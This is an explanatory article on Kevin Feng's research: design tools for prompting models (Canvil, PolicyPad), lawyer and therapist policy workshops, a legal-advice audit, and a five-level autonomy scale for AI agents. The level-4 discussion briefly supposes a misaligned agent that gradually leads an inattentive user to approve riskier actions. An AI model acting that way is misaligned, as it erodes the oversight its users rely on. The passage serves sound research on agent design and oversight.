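# K. J. Kevin Feng on levels of autonomy for AI agents and policy prototyping

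## Kevin Feng's background and the work with product designers

K. J. Kevin Feng is a researcher in human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers and how to design them to suit people. In his doctoral work at the University of Washington, he studies how people who do not develop AI models can decide what those models do, and how far AI systems should act alone. With co-authors, he has built tools for product designers and run workshops in which lawyers and therapists write rules for models. He has also co-written a five-level scale for the autonomy of AI agents (software that uses AI models to take actions, such as browsing the web or editing files). He and his co-authors have proposed that outside bodies certify the highest level at which an agent may run.

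Feng graduated from Princeton in 2021 with a computer science degree and a minor in visual arts, according to an early version of his author profile, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Kevin Feng*. He then moved to Washington's Department of Human Centered Design and Engineering, supported by a 2022 data science fellowship. The later version of the profile adds internships and part-time research posts at Microsoft Research and the Allen Institute for AI. It also lists a 2023 grant from OpenAI's "Democratic Inputs to AI" programme, through which the model developer funded experiments in letting the public help decide what rules AI systems follow.

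The University of Washington's *Allen School researchers recognized at CHI 2026* describes Feng as a PhD student. *HCDE researchers contribute new work at CHI 2026* (Pistorius, 2026) lists two papers with him as first author at the April meeting of CHI, the main conference in his field. One of them, on Cocoa, a system for planning work jointly with an AI agent, won a Best Paper award, which goes to the top 1% of submissions. The university was still reporting his papers in its department news on 2 July 2026 (University of Washington, 2026). Feng has repeatedly written papers with two Washington academics, David W. McDonald and Amy X. Zhang. McDonald worked on both of the design studies described below, and Zhang joined for the second and for much of the work that followed.

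### Models, prompts and policies

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on an enormous quantity of text to produce more text, then trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Training one from scratch costs so much that most companies with an "AI feature" rent a model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic and adapt it. They can fine-tune it, which means continuing the training on their own examples to change the numbers inside the model. Or they can leave the model unchanged and write a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that accompanies every message a user sends. A system prompt could be as short as "Always answer in under fifty words", but real ones often run to pages.

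Alignment is the wider problem of getting a model's behaviour to match what people want from it, and much of the difficulty is deciding which people. Developers address this partly by writing documents that set out how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. Both cover what a model should do when a user asks for something that the business running the product has ruled out. A written set of rules, guidelines and aims like these is an LLM policy ("policy" here does not mean legislation).

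A system prompt is much smaller, and it operates inside limits the model's developer has already set. But whoever writes one for a recipe app still has to decide who the model is talking to, what it should refuse, and how it should sound. In many companies an engineer makes those decisions. In his early work, Feng asks whether designers could make them.

These designers work in user experience, or UX. They decide how a product behaves for the person using it, including what appears on the screen and in what order, how messages read, and what happens when something goes wrong. They interview users, draw rough versions of an interface, watch where people struggle with them, and redraw them.

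### AI as a design material

Designers often talk about software as a material, like wood or glass. A furniture maker knows how oak splits and which joints it will hold, and that knowledge shapes the chair. In *How Do UX Practitioners Communicate AI as a Design Material?*, Feng, Coppock and McDonald (2023) extend the analogy using design scholar Dennis Doordan's distinction between the preparation of a material (fabrication), its use in a product (application) and its reception by the public (appreciation). With AI, data scientists do the fabrication, so designers receive a finished model they have never handled and are surprised by its mistakes.

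So the researchers let designers train a model themselves. They recruited 27 UX professionals (21 designers and 6 UX researchers), nearly all in the United States. Only 7 had designed anything with AI before, although 15 had studied it in a course, workshop or online tutorial. Each participant joined a two-hour video call, which began with a ten-minute tutorial on Teachable Machine, a free Google tool that trains an image classifier on pictures the user uploads. They then had about 75 minutes to design a phone app that judges a person's eating habits from photos of meals.

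The materials included 300 food pictures with three sets of labels: healthy or unhealthy; appetiser, entrée or dessert; and five food groups. Participants could train a model on each set, pick one, and prepare about ten slides for imaginary colleagues. A half-hour interview followed.

Participants named accuracy more often than anything else as the thing colleagues would need to know, and one remarked that "if it's not accurate, then the rest is meaningless", but none of the 27 presentations reported it. Many participants instead copied the bar chart that Teachable Machine draws for a single picture, which shows how strongly the model favours each label for that picture. Accuracy is the share of pictures in a test set that the model labels correctly. A model can give the label "vegetable" 92% when the picture shows a cake. The tool does calculate accuracy, but shows it under an "Advanced"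 menu, and several participants who opened the menu did not understand what they found there. A few also thought their model could estimate the weight of a meal, although none of the training labels concerned weight.

The designers did better on risks. Many gave risks a whole slide and described specific problems: what counts as "healthy" varies between cultures, people might game a score for healthy eating, and an app that judges meals may make its users feel ashamed. They also proposed sensible next steps, such as training on food from more cultures and letting users correct the model. Feng and colleagues were pleasantly surprised that the designers came up with this after less than two hours of tinkering.

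Nobody in the study designed the app without Teachable Machine, so there is no way to separate what participants learned by training a model from what a thoughtful designer would have written anyway. The broader finding, that tinkering widens the common ground between designers and engineers, is also weakly supported because no engineers took part. It rests on designers' expectation that a demonstration would help, which is plausible but untested. The study establishes the confusion about accuracy fairly well, because it is visible on the slides.

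One of the paper's proposals addresses that confusion. Ordinary prototypes are deterministic, so pressing a button always brings up the same screen. Feng, Coppock and McDonald suggest prototypes that fail as often as the model does. If the classifier recognises vegetables 75% of the time, a test user who uploads a salad should have a 75% chance of landing on the correct screen and a 25% chance of landing on a wrong one. By watching how people react to these errors, the designer learns what the engineer's accuracy figure means for users.

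### From waiting for engineers to Canvil

Teachable Machine trains small classifiers. By mid-2023 companies were putting language models into many products, and a language model takes instructions in English, which removes much of the technical barrier. For *CANVIL* (Feng, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), Feng, then at Microsoft Research, worked with Q. Vera Liao, Ziang Xiao, Jennifer Wortman Vaughan, Zhang and McDonald. They began by asking what designers were doing with language models. In June and July 2023 they interviewed 12 designers at a large technology company for half an hour each. All 12 were working on products that used LLMs.

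The designers mostly had to wait for engineers. One wanted to know how a machine-written summary would look at 50, 100 and 150 characters, and had to ask engineers to run each version and send back the results. Another said such requests could take up to a couple of weeks. Some did not know who adapted the model in their own product, or how. Yet they had clear opinions about its behaviour. One had seen a model in workplace software ask the user for a riddle. Another had noticed that the model stumbled over industry acronyms, and suggested putting a glossary in the system prompt. The interviews covered twelve people at one company in the first summer after ChatGPT's release, so they are weak evidence of how common such delays were, and weaker evidence of how common they are now. They do show that these designers had useful observations about the model's behaviour that they could not easily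 act on.

Several designers had tried chatbots and the developers' test pages, and found that these helped them write prompts but were separate from the program they designed in. Unlike a prompt engineer, a designer with a working prompt still has to fit the model's reply into a screen, and the screen may change what the reply should be. These tools leave out what Feng and colleagues call *designerly adaptation*, in which designers turn their requirements into model behaviour, look at what the model does, and revise the requirements or the interface in response.

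Canvil, their tool for doing it, is a widget, a small shared program that sits on the page in Figma, a popular collaborative design application. It looks like a card containing a form with five fields, which the team based on prompt-writing advice in technical documentation and research papers. The example below uses the exercise they later gave to designers, a fictional app called Feasto that suggests three-course menus from the ingredients a user has at home. The entries illustrate how the form might be filled in for users in Turkey, based on the study's description of that group.

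| Field | What it covers | Example entry |
|---|---|---|
| Model profile | Role, character and tone | A relaxed home cook who knows Mediterranean food |
| Audience setting | Who will use it | People in Turkey, many of whom eat halal and treat recipes as loose guidelines |
| Core instructions | Steps to follow, format of input and output | Read the list of ingredients and suggest a starter, a main course and a dessert |
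| Guardrails | Sensitive or off-topic cases | No pork or alcohol; during Ramadan, offer meals for before dawn and after dusk |
| Example inputs/outputs | Samples of the intended behaviour | "Lamb, pita, dates" followed by a suitable menu |

When the designer presses "Generate", Canvil pastes each form entry under a heading, such as "Context" for the profile and "Users" for the audience. It ends with an instruction telling the model that it is the model just described and should follow the instructions closely. Canvil does no training and sends this text to an OpenAI model as the system prompt, along with the user's message and a few settings. One setting is "temperature", which controls how much the replies vary. The team relabelled it "creative randomness" after an interviewee complained about the jargon.

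The user's message can come from a test box on the card or from the design itself. To use the design, the designer tells Canvil which text in the mock-up to read and which to overwrite. For example, if the ingredients box in the Feasto mock-up contains "lamb, pita, dates", Canvil reads it and puts the menu where a real user would see it. If the menu runs off the bottom of the screen, the designer can add a word limit to the core instructions, or keep the long text and redraw the screen so that each course unfolds separately. A copy of the card keeps all its contents, so the designer can easily change one field and compare the two results side by side.

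### What 17 designers did with it

The researchers tested Canvil with 17 people in six groups. Eight came from a technology company and had designed LLM products before; nine came from a university's online design community and had not. Each session lasted 90 minutes, including 40 for the design task. Participants worked separately on Feasto for at least two of three audiences (the American west coast, Turkey and India), then met to compare results.

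The designers adjusted both the model's replies and the interface. One kept rewriting the form until the reply was short enough to scroll through comfortably. Another could not get the level of detail right through instructions alone, so they added a box where users could say how detailed they wanted the recipe to be. That change to the interface, prompted by a limit of the model, is probably the best single illustration of designerly adaptation.

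Others kept the same screen for every audience and varied the model behind it. A designer working on the Indian version told the model to say "brinjal" for eggplant. Another wrote two characters for the same users, a hurried head chef at a New Delhi restaurant and a mother helping her son cook in a hostel. One participant worked out that the Turkish version could be freer with recipes than the American one but had to be stricter about ingredients, since a wrong ingredient could violate someone's religious practice.

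Participants complained that they could not tell how much detail a field needed or what effect each field had, and some thought the fields overlapped. The same prompt gave different replies on different runs, which makes it awkward to design a layout around them. One participant found it hard to work on the model and the interface at once. Two wanted to connect Canvil to their own teams' models, because a general-purpose model did not show what their users would get.

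Canvil scored an average of 69.94 out of 100 on a standard ten-question usability survey. The authors call this above average, the usual benchmark being 68. But with 17 respondents and a standard deviation of 12.18, the standard error is about 3 points, so the score is indistinguishable from that benchmark. The authors offer it only as a basic check, which is about all it can support.

### What a technology probe can show

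Feng and colleagues deliberately had every group in the study use Canvil for the Feasto task. They built Canvil as a "technology probe", a working prototype that researchers give people to find out how they might take up a new practice. On this view, a probe should be judged by whether it sheds light on the practice, and comparing it with a rival tool would answer a different question. Designers in 2023 were barely adapting models, so the researchers had little existing behaviour to observe and had to provoke some.

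That is a reasonable defence of the method, but the test is lenient, because almost any working tool would produce something interesting if 17 designers used it for 90 minutes. The study can show that the practice is possible. Designers with no experience of LLM products could turn a page of notes about users into instructions for a model, and some then changed their interfaces because of the model's output. The study can also reveal problems that nobody had thought to ask about. For example, one designer disliked having model output written straight into a layout.

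The study cannot show that Canvil works better than a chatbot in another browser tab, or that its five fields work better than one empty box. The second limit matters because Feng and his coauthors defend the structured form against earlier tools with an open text field. They concede that the form is just one possible structure and that a different one might have produced different results. A comparison would not be difficult to set up. Half the designers could use the form and half a blank box, and people from the intended audience could rate the menus without knowing which ones came from the form.

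The study did not include those people. Nobody in Turkey or India used a Feasto menu, and the authors wrote the "user research" themselves, in a few short paragraphs. Each designer also saw only a handful of replies. A rule against pork that holds for five test menus may fail on the five-hundredth, and the authors say that a product would need formal evaluation across many more inputs, with technical staff involved. The study also can't show whether a company would ship the instructions a designer had written, because the app was fictional and had no engineers or managers.

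The choice of food also made the task easier than many real ones. The researchers picked it, as Feng had in the earlier study, because everyone understands meals. A designer with no special training can guess most of what a menu planner should avoid, but knows much less about how a model should answer someone who mentions suicide or asks whether to sign a contract. In Feng's later workshops, therapists and lawyers did the drafting for cases like these.

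## Lawyers and therapists writing rules for language models

In August 2023, before the work with therapists, a team led by Inyoung Cheong, with Feng as a co-author, held seven video workshops with 20 legal experts: 12 attorneys, four law professors, three students and a researcher. The team wanted to know when a general chatbot such as ChatGPT should answer a legal question from a member of the public, and what kind of answer it should give (Cheong, Xia and colleagues, 2024, *(A)I Am Not a Lawyer, But…*).

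The team used cases, as law schools do, because general principles give a developer little to work with. Most lawyers would probably agree, for example, that a chatbot should be accurate and careful. They prepared 33 realistic questions, adapted from Reddit's legal advice forum and from the practice of an attorney on the team. Each participant picked a few and chose among seven kinds of response, which ranged from a bare content warning and a refusal, through relevant facts and help in thinking the problem over, to a recommended course of action. The group then explained their choices to one another for about half an hour.

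In one case from the University of Washington's *To Advise or Not to Advise?*, the owner of a mobile game that collects player data and runs advertisements asks what the company's legal strategy should cover. The experts wanted to know where the game operated, whether children played it, and what data the advertisers collected. From many such answers, Cheong and colleagues compiled 25 factors in four groups: the user, the question, the abilities of the AI, and the effects on the user and other people. Some of these facts are hard for a chatbot to discover. For example, a drink-driving charge could lead to deportation for someone on DACA, the programme that shields some immigrants who arrived as children. That changes the whole approach to a plea bargain, but a chatbot has no obvious reason to ask about immigration status.

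Most of the experts wanted the model to give legal information but not legal opinions. It could tell a user that drunk driving is illegal in Washington state, but not whether falling asleep drunk in a parked car counts, because that applies the law to the user's own situation. Opinions also included recommending steps, predicting who would win, and weighing an action's risks against its rewards. Many American states already set a similar limit on people without a law licence. Texas court staff, for example, may explain how to file a small claim but may not say whether filing a different kind of case would be better.

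Recommending an action got few votes. An appendix scores each participant by the most generous response they accepted in each case, and the scores imply that at least three of the 20 chose a recommendation at least once. Two of them, an attorney and a student, chose it in both of their cases. Elsewhere, Cheong and colleagues cite all three on what a model must avoid to stay clear of legal opinion. The three participants may have been describing that limit without endorsing it. Or they may have accepted it in principle but chosen a recommendation anyway when considering a particular person's problem, which would be a good argument for using cases.

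Participants were more enthusiastic about follow-up questions, since lawyers spend much of a first meeting finding out what happened. But some worried about confidentiality. A court can order a chatbot company to hand over a conversation that would be privileged between a lawyer and a client.

The workshops included no clients, and clients may want something different. Lay people can tell a language model from a lawyer and still favour the model's advice, according to *Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers* (2024).

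### How chatbots answer legal questions now

Three years later, chatbots routinely give the legal advice that most of these lawyers wanted them to withhold. For *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice*, Escher, Elliott and colleagues (2026) collected 65 court cases about people who had practised law without a licence, in areas such as immigration and foreclosure. They rewrote each case as a first-person account of the client's problem, followed by three requests for help that the court had reserved for lawyers. In November 2026 they reported results for 23 models released since 2023. Of 26,910 replies, 58.4% contained legal advice, and newer models gave it more often (p = 0.0038). Newer models also seemed to refer users to lawyers less often, but the evidence for that trend is weaker (p = 0.077), and 81% of all replies still contained a referral.

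The 58.4% comes from requests the researchers wrote to draw out advice, so it does not estimate how often models cross the line in ordinary conversations. The researchers counted a reply if any part of it crossed the line, whatever disclaimers came with it. In their foreclosure example, even supplying a template for a court document counted. An AI model labelled the replies. Its agreement with two human annotators was about 0.6 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The two humans scored 0.78 with each other.

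In its 2023 constitution for Claude, Anthropic instructed the model to avoid appearing to give specific legal advice and to suggest consulting a lawyer. The company dropped that instruction in January 2026. Claude Fable 5, released afterwards, gave legal advice 35.6 percentage points more often than the older Claude Haiku 4.5. The policy change is a plausible cause, but Haiku was the default free model and Fable the top paid one, so they differ in many other ways.

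Four attorneys each read ten of the conversations. Their main complaint, close to the one from 2023, was that the chatbots did not ask for the facts. People hurt in a car crash tend to mention broken bones, so a lawyer also asks about neurological injuries, but the chatbots didn't. When homeowners wanted to stop a foreclosure sale, the chatbots suggested ways to stop it without asking questions to find out whether a delay would help them.

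Lawyers have an interest in keeping this work for themselves. Escher and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers file more complaints about unlicensed practice than consumers do, and that most enforcement officials see few serious injuries to consumers in a given year. The attorneys may still be right about the car crash, but a profession's opinion of what a chatbot should refuse to do needs checking against what happens to users.

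### Writing rules without a model to try them on

The 2023 workshops produced considerations for developers, which someone else still had to turn into rules. In *Policy Prototyping for LLMs*, Feng, Cheong and colleagues (2024) criticize most efforts to involve the public for following this linear process. In Collective Constitutional AI, for instance, a representative sample of Americans proposed and voted on statements for a constitution, and researchers then fine-tuned a model on the result. The voters could not try a model while voting, so they would discover any unintended effects of a statement only after training, when it was too late to revise it.

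From January to April 2024, Feng and his colleagues took part in 19 online workshops that an AI company ran with nine experts, eight of whom held doctorates. *PolicyPad* (Feng, Kuo and colleagues, 2025), a paper presented at CHI 2026, identifies the company as OpenAI and the experts' field as mental health. The experts sorted examples of what users might write to a chatbot, then drafted and voted on rules for the replies.

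The experts could not see how their rules affected a model's replies. One expert pointed out that therapists sometimes help a client by playing down a feeling, but a model would struggle to judge when to do it. The group wrote a rule against doing so. Nobody checked whether a model would obey the rule, or whether obeying it would make the replies worse in some other way. The experts had internet access and could have tried the rule on a public chatbot, but the researchers never saw anyone do so.

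Feng and colleagues took four principles from the workshops:

- Let people experiment with a model that follows their draft while they are still writing it.
- Have them work together in real time. Participants said that colleagues raised points they would have missed, and they settled some disagreements quickly.
- Keep the draft rough. The experts lost a lot of time to wording, which other people or an AI model could tidy up later.
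- Work from scenarios, meaning example conversations between a user and an AI.

The last principle came from discussions such as one about a user with dark thoughts. One expert wanted the model to ask how severe the thoughts were and how long they had lasted. Another suggested asking the user to rate how safe they felt from zero to ten. A third wanted the model to find out what the user could afford before recommending a therapist.

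Feng and colleagues call this way of drafting a policy "policy prototyping." Governments have tried something similar with public policy, but it can take years to learn what a new regulation does. With a language model, the group can put the draft in the system prompt and see a different reply within moments.

### One rule from complaint to revision

Feng and colleagues built a tool called PolicyPad for this, after trying three early versions with the psychologists from the OpenAI workshops. It looks like a shared online document with a private sidebar where each person can test the model without disturbing the others. The paper demonstrates it with an imaginary policy for financial advice. A rule from that policy might develop as follows.

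The group begins with scenarios. Suppose that in one, a user asks whether to put all their savings into a single company, and the model says yes without asking about debts or mentioning the limits of its knowledge. A member flags the reply, and the scenario's link in the shared document glows orange so that the others take a look.

The heuristics are standards for the policy itself. One starting heuristic in the study was that a statement should make its scope clear if it applies only in some situations. Groups can add their own heuristics as the draft grows.

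The group then drafts a statement. The example in the paper tells the model to use cautious, neutral language, avoid prescribing a course of action, and disclose its limitations early in the conversation.

Finally, the group tests the draft, which PolicyPad adds to the system prompt of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, much as Canvil did with a designer's form. Suppose the new reply discloses the model's limits but still assumes that the user has no debts. The group opens the reply as a "spotlight", which everyone can edit, and inserts a question about debts. Based on this edit, a second model, OpenAI's o4-mini, suggests a general statement that would produce replies like the edited one, perhaps that the model should ask for missing financial facts before discussing an investment. The group accepts the statement and saves the policy.

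When the group saves a rule, the model answers every scenario again, so the group can see side effects. If the model now asks about debts when a user only wanted to know what a bond is, the group can limit the rule to requests for personal advice and repeat the cycle.

### Testing PolicyPad with 22 experts

Feng and colleagues tried PolicyPad with 10 mental health experts and 12 legal experts, in eight groups of two to four. Five of the mental health experts had been in the OpenAI workshops. Each group wrote two parts of a policy, one on conversational tone and one on firm limits ("guardrails"). They used PolicyPad for one part and a simpler editor for the other, and the researchers varied the order and which editor went with which part.

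| | PolicyPad | Simpler editor |
|---|---|---|
| Shared document and a model that follows it | Yes | Yes |
| Scenarios | Five full conversations, built in | Users' opening messages, in a separate document on request |
| Heuristics | Yes, with automatic checks | No |
| AI-suggested statements | Yes | No |
| Demonstration and practice | 15 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Drafting time | 25 minutes | 25 minutes |
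| Novel statements | 40 (51.9%) | 10 (18.2%) |

The percentages imply that the groups wrote 77 statements with PolicyPad and 55 without it. Afterwards, each expert rated policies from another group in the same field. Policies from both systems typically scored 4 out of 5, and the ratings did not differ significantly on whether the policies covered important considerations (p = 0.65) or whether the experts agreed with them (p = 0.74). PolicyPad's policies had a measured advantage only in novelty, so any claim that they were better depends heavily on how the researchers judged novelty.

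The researchers checked whether each statement was novel by comparing it with OpenAI's Model Spec, Anthropic's constitution for Claude and the principles from Cheong's legal workshops. GPT-4.1 assessed each statement three times, using a different definition of novelty each time, and the researchers kept only the statements that passed all three. The model also extracted related passages from the existing documents, and Feng checked them. Two members of the research team then judged the remaining statements independently. Their initial kappa was 0.41, which is moderate agreement at best. They discussed their disagreements and counted the two statements they could not agree on as not novel.

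This procedure is strict in some ways, since a statement had to pass three prompts and two people. But the low kappa suggests that the annotators began with different ideas of what "novel" meant, and the published examples show why. Feng and colleagues illustrate what was new in the policies with one group of lawyers' rule that the model should answer "what can I do" questions and leave "what should I do" questions to a lawyer. This rule is very close to the line Cheong's lawyers had drawn between information and opinion, and Anthropic's 2023 constitution already included an instruction to suggest a lawyer. Much of the novelty seems to be extra detail on when and how to do things that the existing documents mention only briefly, which is useful to a developer but a smaller achievement than "novel" suggests.

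The annotators belonged to the team that built the tool, and the paper does not describe hiding from them which system each statement came from. The 34-percentage-point difference is too large to be due to chance if each statement is treated as independent. But the statements came from only eight groups, and one productive group could have written many of them.

### Where the new ideas came from

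The experts accepted every policy statement that o4-mini suggested. Only PolicyPad included these suggestions, and the results do not separate them from the statements the experts wrote themselves. Some of the 40 novel statements may therefore be novel because o4-mini suggested them.

o4-mini made a suggestion only after the group had edited a reply, so the suggestions did start from something an expert had done. One participant said the suggestions helped put thoughts into words. If that was all they did, the ideas still belong to the experts. But another participant liked suggestions that were not quite right because they prompted other ideas, and one mental health group wrote slowly until the suggestions arrived, then much faster. This looks more like co-writing. A 100% acceptance rate is also a little worrying in a study meant to get expert judgement into a policy, since one would expect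 experts to reject at least a few suggestions.

The heuristics may explain part of the difference too. One of them asked groups to draw on real professional practice, and in three of the four mental health groups it led to a discussion of motivational interviewing, a technique therapists use to help clients find their own reasons to change. General documents such as the Model Spec probably don't cover it in depth, so statements about it would have a good chance of counting as novel. A sentence of instructions at the top of the simpler editor might have had much the same effect.

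The researchers could settle some of this with the existing data by recounting the novel statements, leaving out the AI's suggestions. A new study could give both editors the same heuristics and turn the suggestions on for half the groups. The researchers could also ask o4-mini to write a policy from the scenarios alone and have the same annotators count how many of its statements are novel.

Nobody has shown that the policies help users, even if every idea in them came from the experts. The experts saw replies change the way they wanted, but only in a handful of scenarios with one model, and no member of the public used the result. Some of the rules could plausibly do harm. One legal group wanted the model to withhold help until the user had given details such as the date of an offence and their current legal status. In the 2026 audit, an immigration attorney criticised a chatbot for soliciting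 this kind of information, because the conversation has no legal protection. Both positions are reasonable, and finding out which leaves people better off would take a study of real users.

### Cost, jobs and disagreement

Bringing several professionals together with a facilitator costs more than sending each a questionnaire. In their 2024 paper, Feng and colleagues argue that live discussion yields richer material in less time, and that settling disagreements on the spot saves work later. In the PolicyPad paper, they add that professional bodies such as the American Psychological Association could hold sessions at their own conferences. That might well make recruitment cheaper. Neither paper measures what a good rule costs to produce under either method, so the claim that the savings cover the extra expense is still a guess.

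A therapist who writes a good policy for a language model may also be helping to build a cheaper replacement for therapists. Feng and colleagues answer that policy prototyping gives experts a say in this, and that several groups used it to write rules against imitating a professional. Those rules offer therapists some reassurance if developers adopt them. But a rule that stops the model from acting like a therapist could be a loss for someone who has to wait months to see one. Some of the mental health experts made this argument, and thought a therapist-like model might be acceptable as a stopgap.

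The legal groups split over whether a model should suggest actions at all. Feng and colleagues contrast this with Cheong's workshops, where they say the lawyers unanimously opposed it, although the appendix shows that at least three did not. The two professions also disagreed about empathy, which the mental health experts considered essential and the lawyers undesirable. The researchers propose further rounds with scenarios that target each dispute, which could show that people who disagree about a principle agree on most cases. They also observed that participants rarely challenged one another directly, possibly out of politeness. Agreement within a group is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, and having participants vote privately before the discussion would help.

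Twenty of the 22 participants worked in the United States, and Feng and colleagues say developers should consult experts from other countries before using such policies worldwide. Such consultation is nearly unavoidable for legal rules, because confidentiality and the limits on unlicensed advice vary by jurisdiction.

To involve many more people, they suggest borrowing from tiered citizens' assemblies, in which local groups deliberate in parallel and pass their conclusions up to a regional or national body. Parents or office workers could draft policies alongside the professionals, and a later stage would combine the results. But merging policies tends to remove the detail that made the experts' rules useful. A national assembly could easily agree that chatbots should take care with people in distress, but drop the instruction to give the crisis number first and keep the rest of the message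 short.

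## Five levels of autonomy for AI agents

The therapists and lawyers were writing rules for a model that answers one message and then waits for the next. An AI agent may take dozens of actions between messages, so its developer also has to decide when it should stop and involve the user. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue that a developer can still decide how much an agent does by itself after choosing its model, tools and working environment, so a better agent does not have to work alone for longer. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, published the essay as part of a project on AI and democratic freedoms.

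### Autonomy, agency and capability

The essay depends on distinguishing capability, autonomy and agency. Capability is how well an agent performs tasks, which researchers usually measure with benchmark scores. Autonomy is how far its designers intend it to work without the user's involvement. Agency is the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, which for a software agent depends largely on its tools. Feng and his co-authors use "intention" loosely, to mean whatever prompts an action, so they can set aside whether software really intends anything.

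An agent whose only tool is a calculator has very little agency. But if it runs in the background of an application and does thousands of sums with nobody watching, it has high autonomy. An agent that has a browser and many other tools, but asks its user for feedback before going further, has more agency and less autonomy. A developer who is worried about an agent can therefore take away some of its tools, make it check in more often, or both.

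A developer can limit the autonomy of even the most capable agent by making it stop and ask. A weak agent's autonomy is harder to raise. It can run alone on a simple job, as the essay points out, but on a hard one it will mostly produce bad work. Some designs also rely on a capability. An agent that is supposed to ask before doing anything consequential has to recognise what is consequential. If it doesn't realise that a button emails every customer, it will press the button without asking. Feng and colleagues accept that capability influences autonomy, and they list this recognition problem as an open question. Autonomy can still be a design choice separate from capability, as they argue, but a developer can't be sure that an agent will operate at the chosen level.

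### One request at five levels

Feng and colleagues define each level by the user's role and illustrate all five with the same agent and the same request. The agent shares a computer with the user and can operate it through the screen, browse the web, run code and write documents. The user wants to understand how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

At level 1 the user is an operator and does the planning, such as deciding to read published reports before looking for data. The agent suggests search queries when the user opens a browser, summarises a report at the press of a button, and completes lines of code when the user starts on a chart. It does nothing without an instruction or approval. This level suits expert work in which mistakes have serious consequences or someone is legally accountable for them. It also suits people who want to get better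 at the task. The agent still has to tell chores from judgements, and it should leave judgements, such as which data source to trust, to the user.

At level 2 the user is a collaborator. The agent drafts a plan and the user edits it directly, assigning the agent the reports to read and keeping the hypotheses and data analysis for themselves. They then work in parallel. When the agent hits a paywall, it tells the user, who decides that it can skip the article. If it starts inventing references, the user can take over. This works well when the agent is unreliable at part of the job, or when people want to do part of it themselves, for example to practise a language. But new users don't know what the agent is good at, so they may hand over the wrong tasks.

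At level 3, the user is a consultant. The agent plans the project and does most of it, and the user can comment but may have no way to edit the work or take control. If the agent is writing a report, for example, the user can ask to see the research questions before any data analysis, and the agent rewrites its plan. The agent also shows the user its references and asks which areas to explore further. Level 3 best suits users who know things the agent needs but don't want to do the work themselves. The agent may ask at the wrong moment or about something the user knows nothing about, and one late correction can force it to redo much of the report.

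At level 4 the user is an approver, who hears from the agent only when it gets stuck or is about to do something consequential. The agent displays its plan without inviting comments. It picks the datasets, asks for a key when an analysis tool requires one, and proposes a casual bulleted report for the user to accept or reject. At level 3 it might have asked what the user wanted from the report. This level of autonomy saves time on jobs with many small, low-stakes decisions. Feng and colleagues worry about "rubber stamping", where users lose interest and approve whatever appears, and about a misaligned agent that gradually gets an inattentive user to approve riskier actions. An agent at this level may also store passwords, which attackers could steal.

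At level 5 the user is an observer. The agent finds the data, writes the code, draws the charts and hands over a finished report. The user can read its activity log and press an emergency off switch, but cannot redirect it. Small errors can compound over many steps with nobody to catch them. The authors think the risks may outweigh the benefits in most cases. They find level 5 easier to justify in a sealed test environment, or where someone can show that human help makes the result worse.

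| Level and role | Who plans | Controls the user must have | Examples as of June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | User | Planning; invoking or approving every action | Microsoft Copilot, ChatGPT Canvas |
| 2. Collaborator | Both | Taking over and handing back work; a shared view of progress | OpenAI Operator, Cocoa |
| 3. Consultant | Agent, with the user's feedback | Detailed feedback as well as simple approval | Gemini Deep Research, Replit Agent |
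| 4. Approver | Agent | Approving consequential actions; choosing what needs approval | Devin, Manus |
| 5. Observer | Agent | An emergency off switch | Voyager, The AI Scientist |

### Earlier scales

Engineers have graded automation for decades. Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, trace the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remote-controlled undersea work. It runs from a computer that offers no help to one that decides everything and ignores the human. The levels in between mostly divide up a single decision, for example by having the computer suggest an option and wait for approval, or act first and report afterwards. Feng's levels describe a long job with many decisions, so they have to include a person and an agent working side by side.

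The "Levels of AGI" scale, by Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, is much more recent. Its levels of autonomy describe the AI's role and rise with its capability, whereas Feng's describe the user's role. Lassiter and Bent (2026) draw the same contrast in *Defining AI Agents*. Both scales include a "consultant", which can confuse readers because Morris's is an AI that advises a person and Feng's is a person who advises an AI. Morris and colleagues hold that greater capability makes higher levels of autonomy possible, but they accept that a lower level may still be the better choice. The two scales are therefore closer than Feng and his co-authors suggest when they criticise earlier frameworks for linking strong capabilities to high autonomy.

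### When the user is another agent

In the essay, the user is whoever issues the initial request, which can be another AI. If a person asks a chatbot a medical question and the chatbot passes it to a specialist medical agent, the person is the chatbot's user and the chatbot is the medical agent's user.

Now suppose the medical agent runs at level 1 and the chatbot at level 5. The medical agent acts only when its operator invokes it, but that operator is the chatbot, and the person can only switch the chatbot off. Level 1 is the correct label for the medical agent under the definition, even though no human closely supervises it.

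A definition like this is useful to engineers, who need to know how two agents will divide a job. But for oversight, a level is almost meaningless unless one knows who the user is. To fix this, a label could also give the level at which the nearest human is involved. Liu and colleagues' risk framework addresses part of the problem by assigning a group of agents the highest risk tier of any member.

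Other agents have no obvious user. Companies now run agents that start work when an email arrives or a database changes, without anybody making a request. The closest thing to a user is probably the employee who set up the trigger, perhaps months earlier.

### Uptake and criticism in 2026

The TrustX framework is the clearest example of others building on the scale. Liu and colleagues at the Responsible AI Institute wrote it to help organisations sort their agents into three risk tiers. The assessor picks one of Feng's five levels, then scores the agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, such as how sensitive its data is and whether anyone can reverse its actions. Levels 1 and 2 count as low risk, and levels 3 and 4 as medium. Level 5, or a score of 3 on any dimension, puts the agent in the high-risk tier.

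In their worked examples, a low level does not guarantee a low tier. A decision-support tool at level 1 or 2 lands in the top tier because it may handle regulated data, such as medical or financial records, while a purchasing agent at level 3 lands in the middle tier. The five levels also affect the result less than their prominence suggests. Autonomy is already one of the twelve dimensions, and an agent that works without real-time oversight scores 3 on it, which is enough by itself for the top tier. Levels 3 and 4 matter only in borderline cases, and the calculation does not distinguish an operator from a collaborator.

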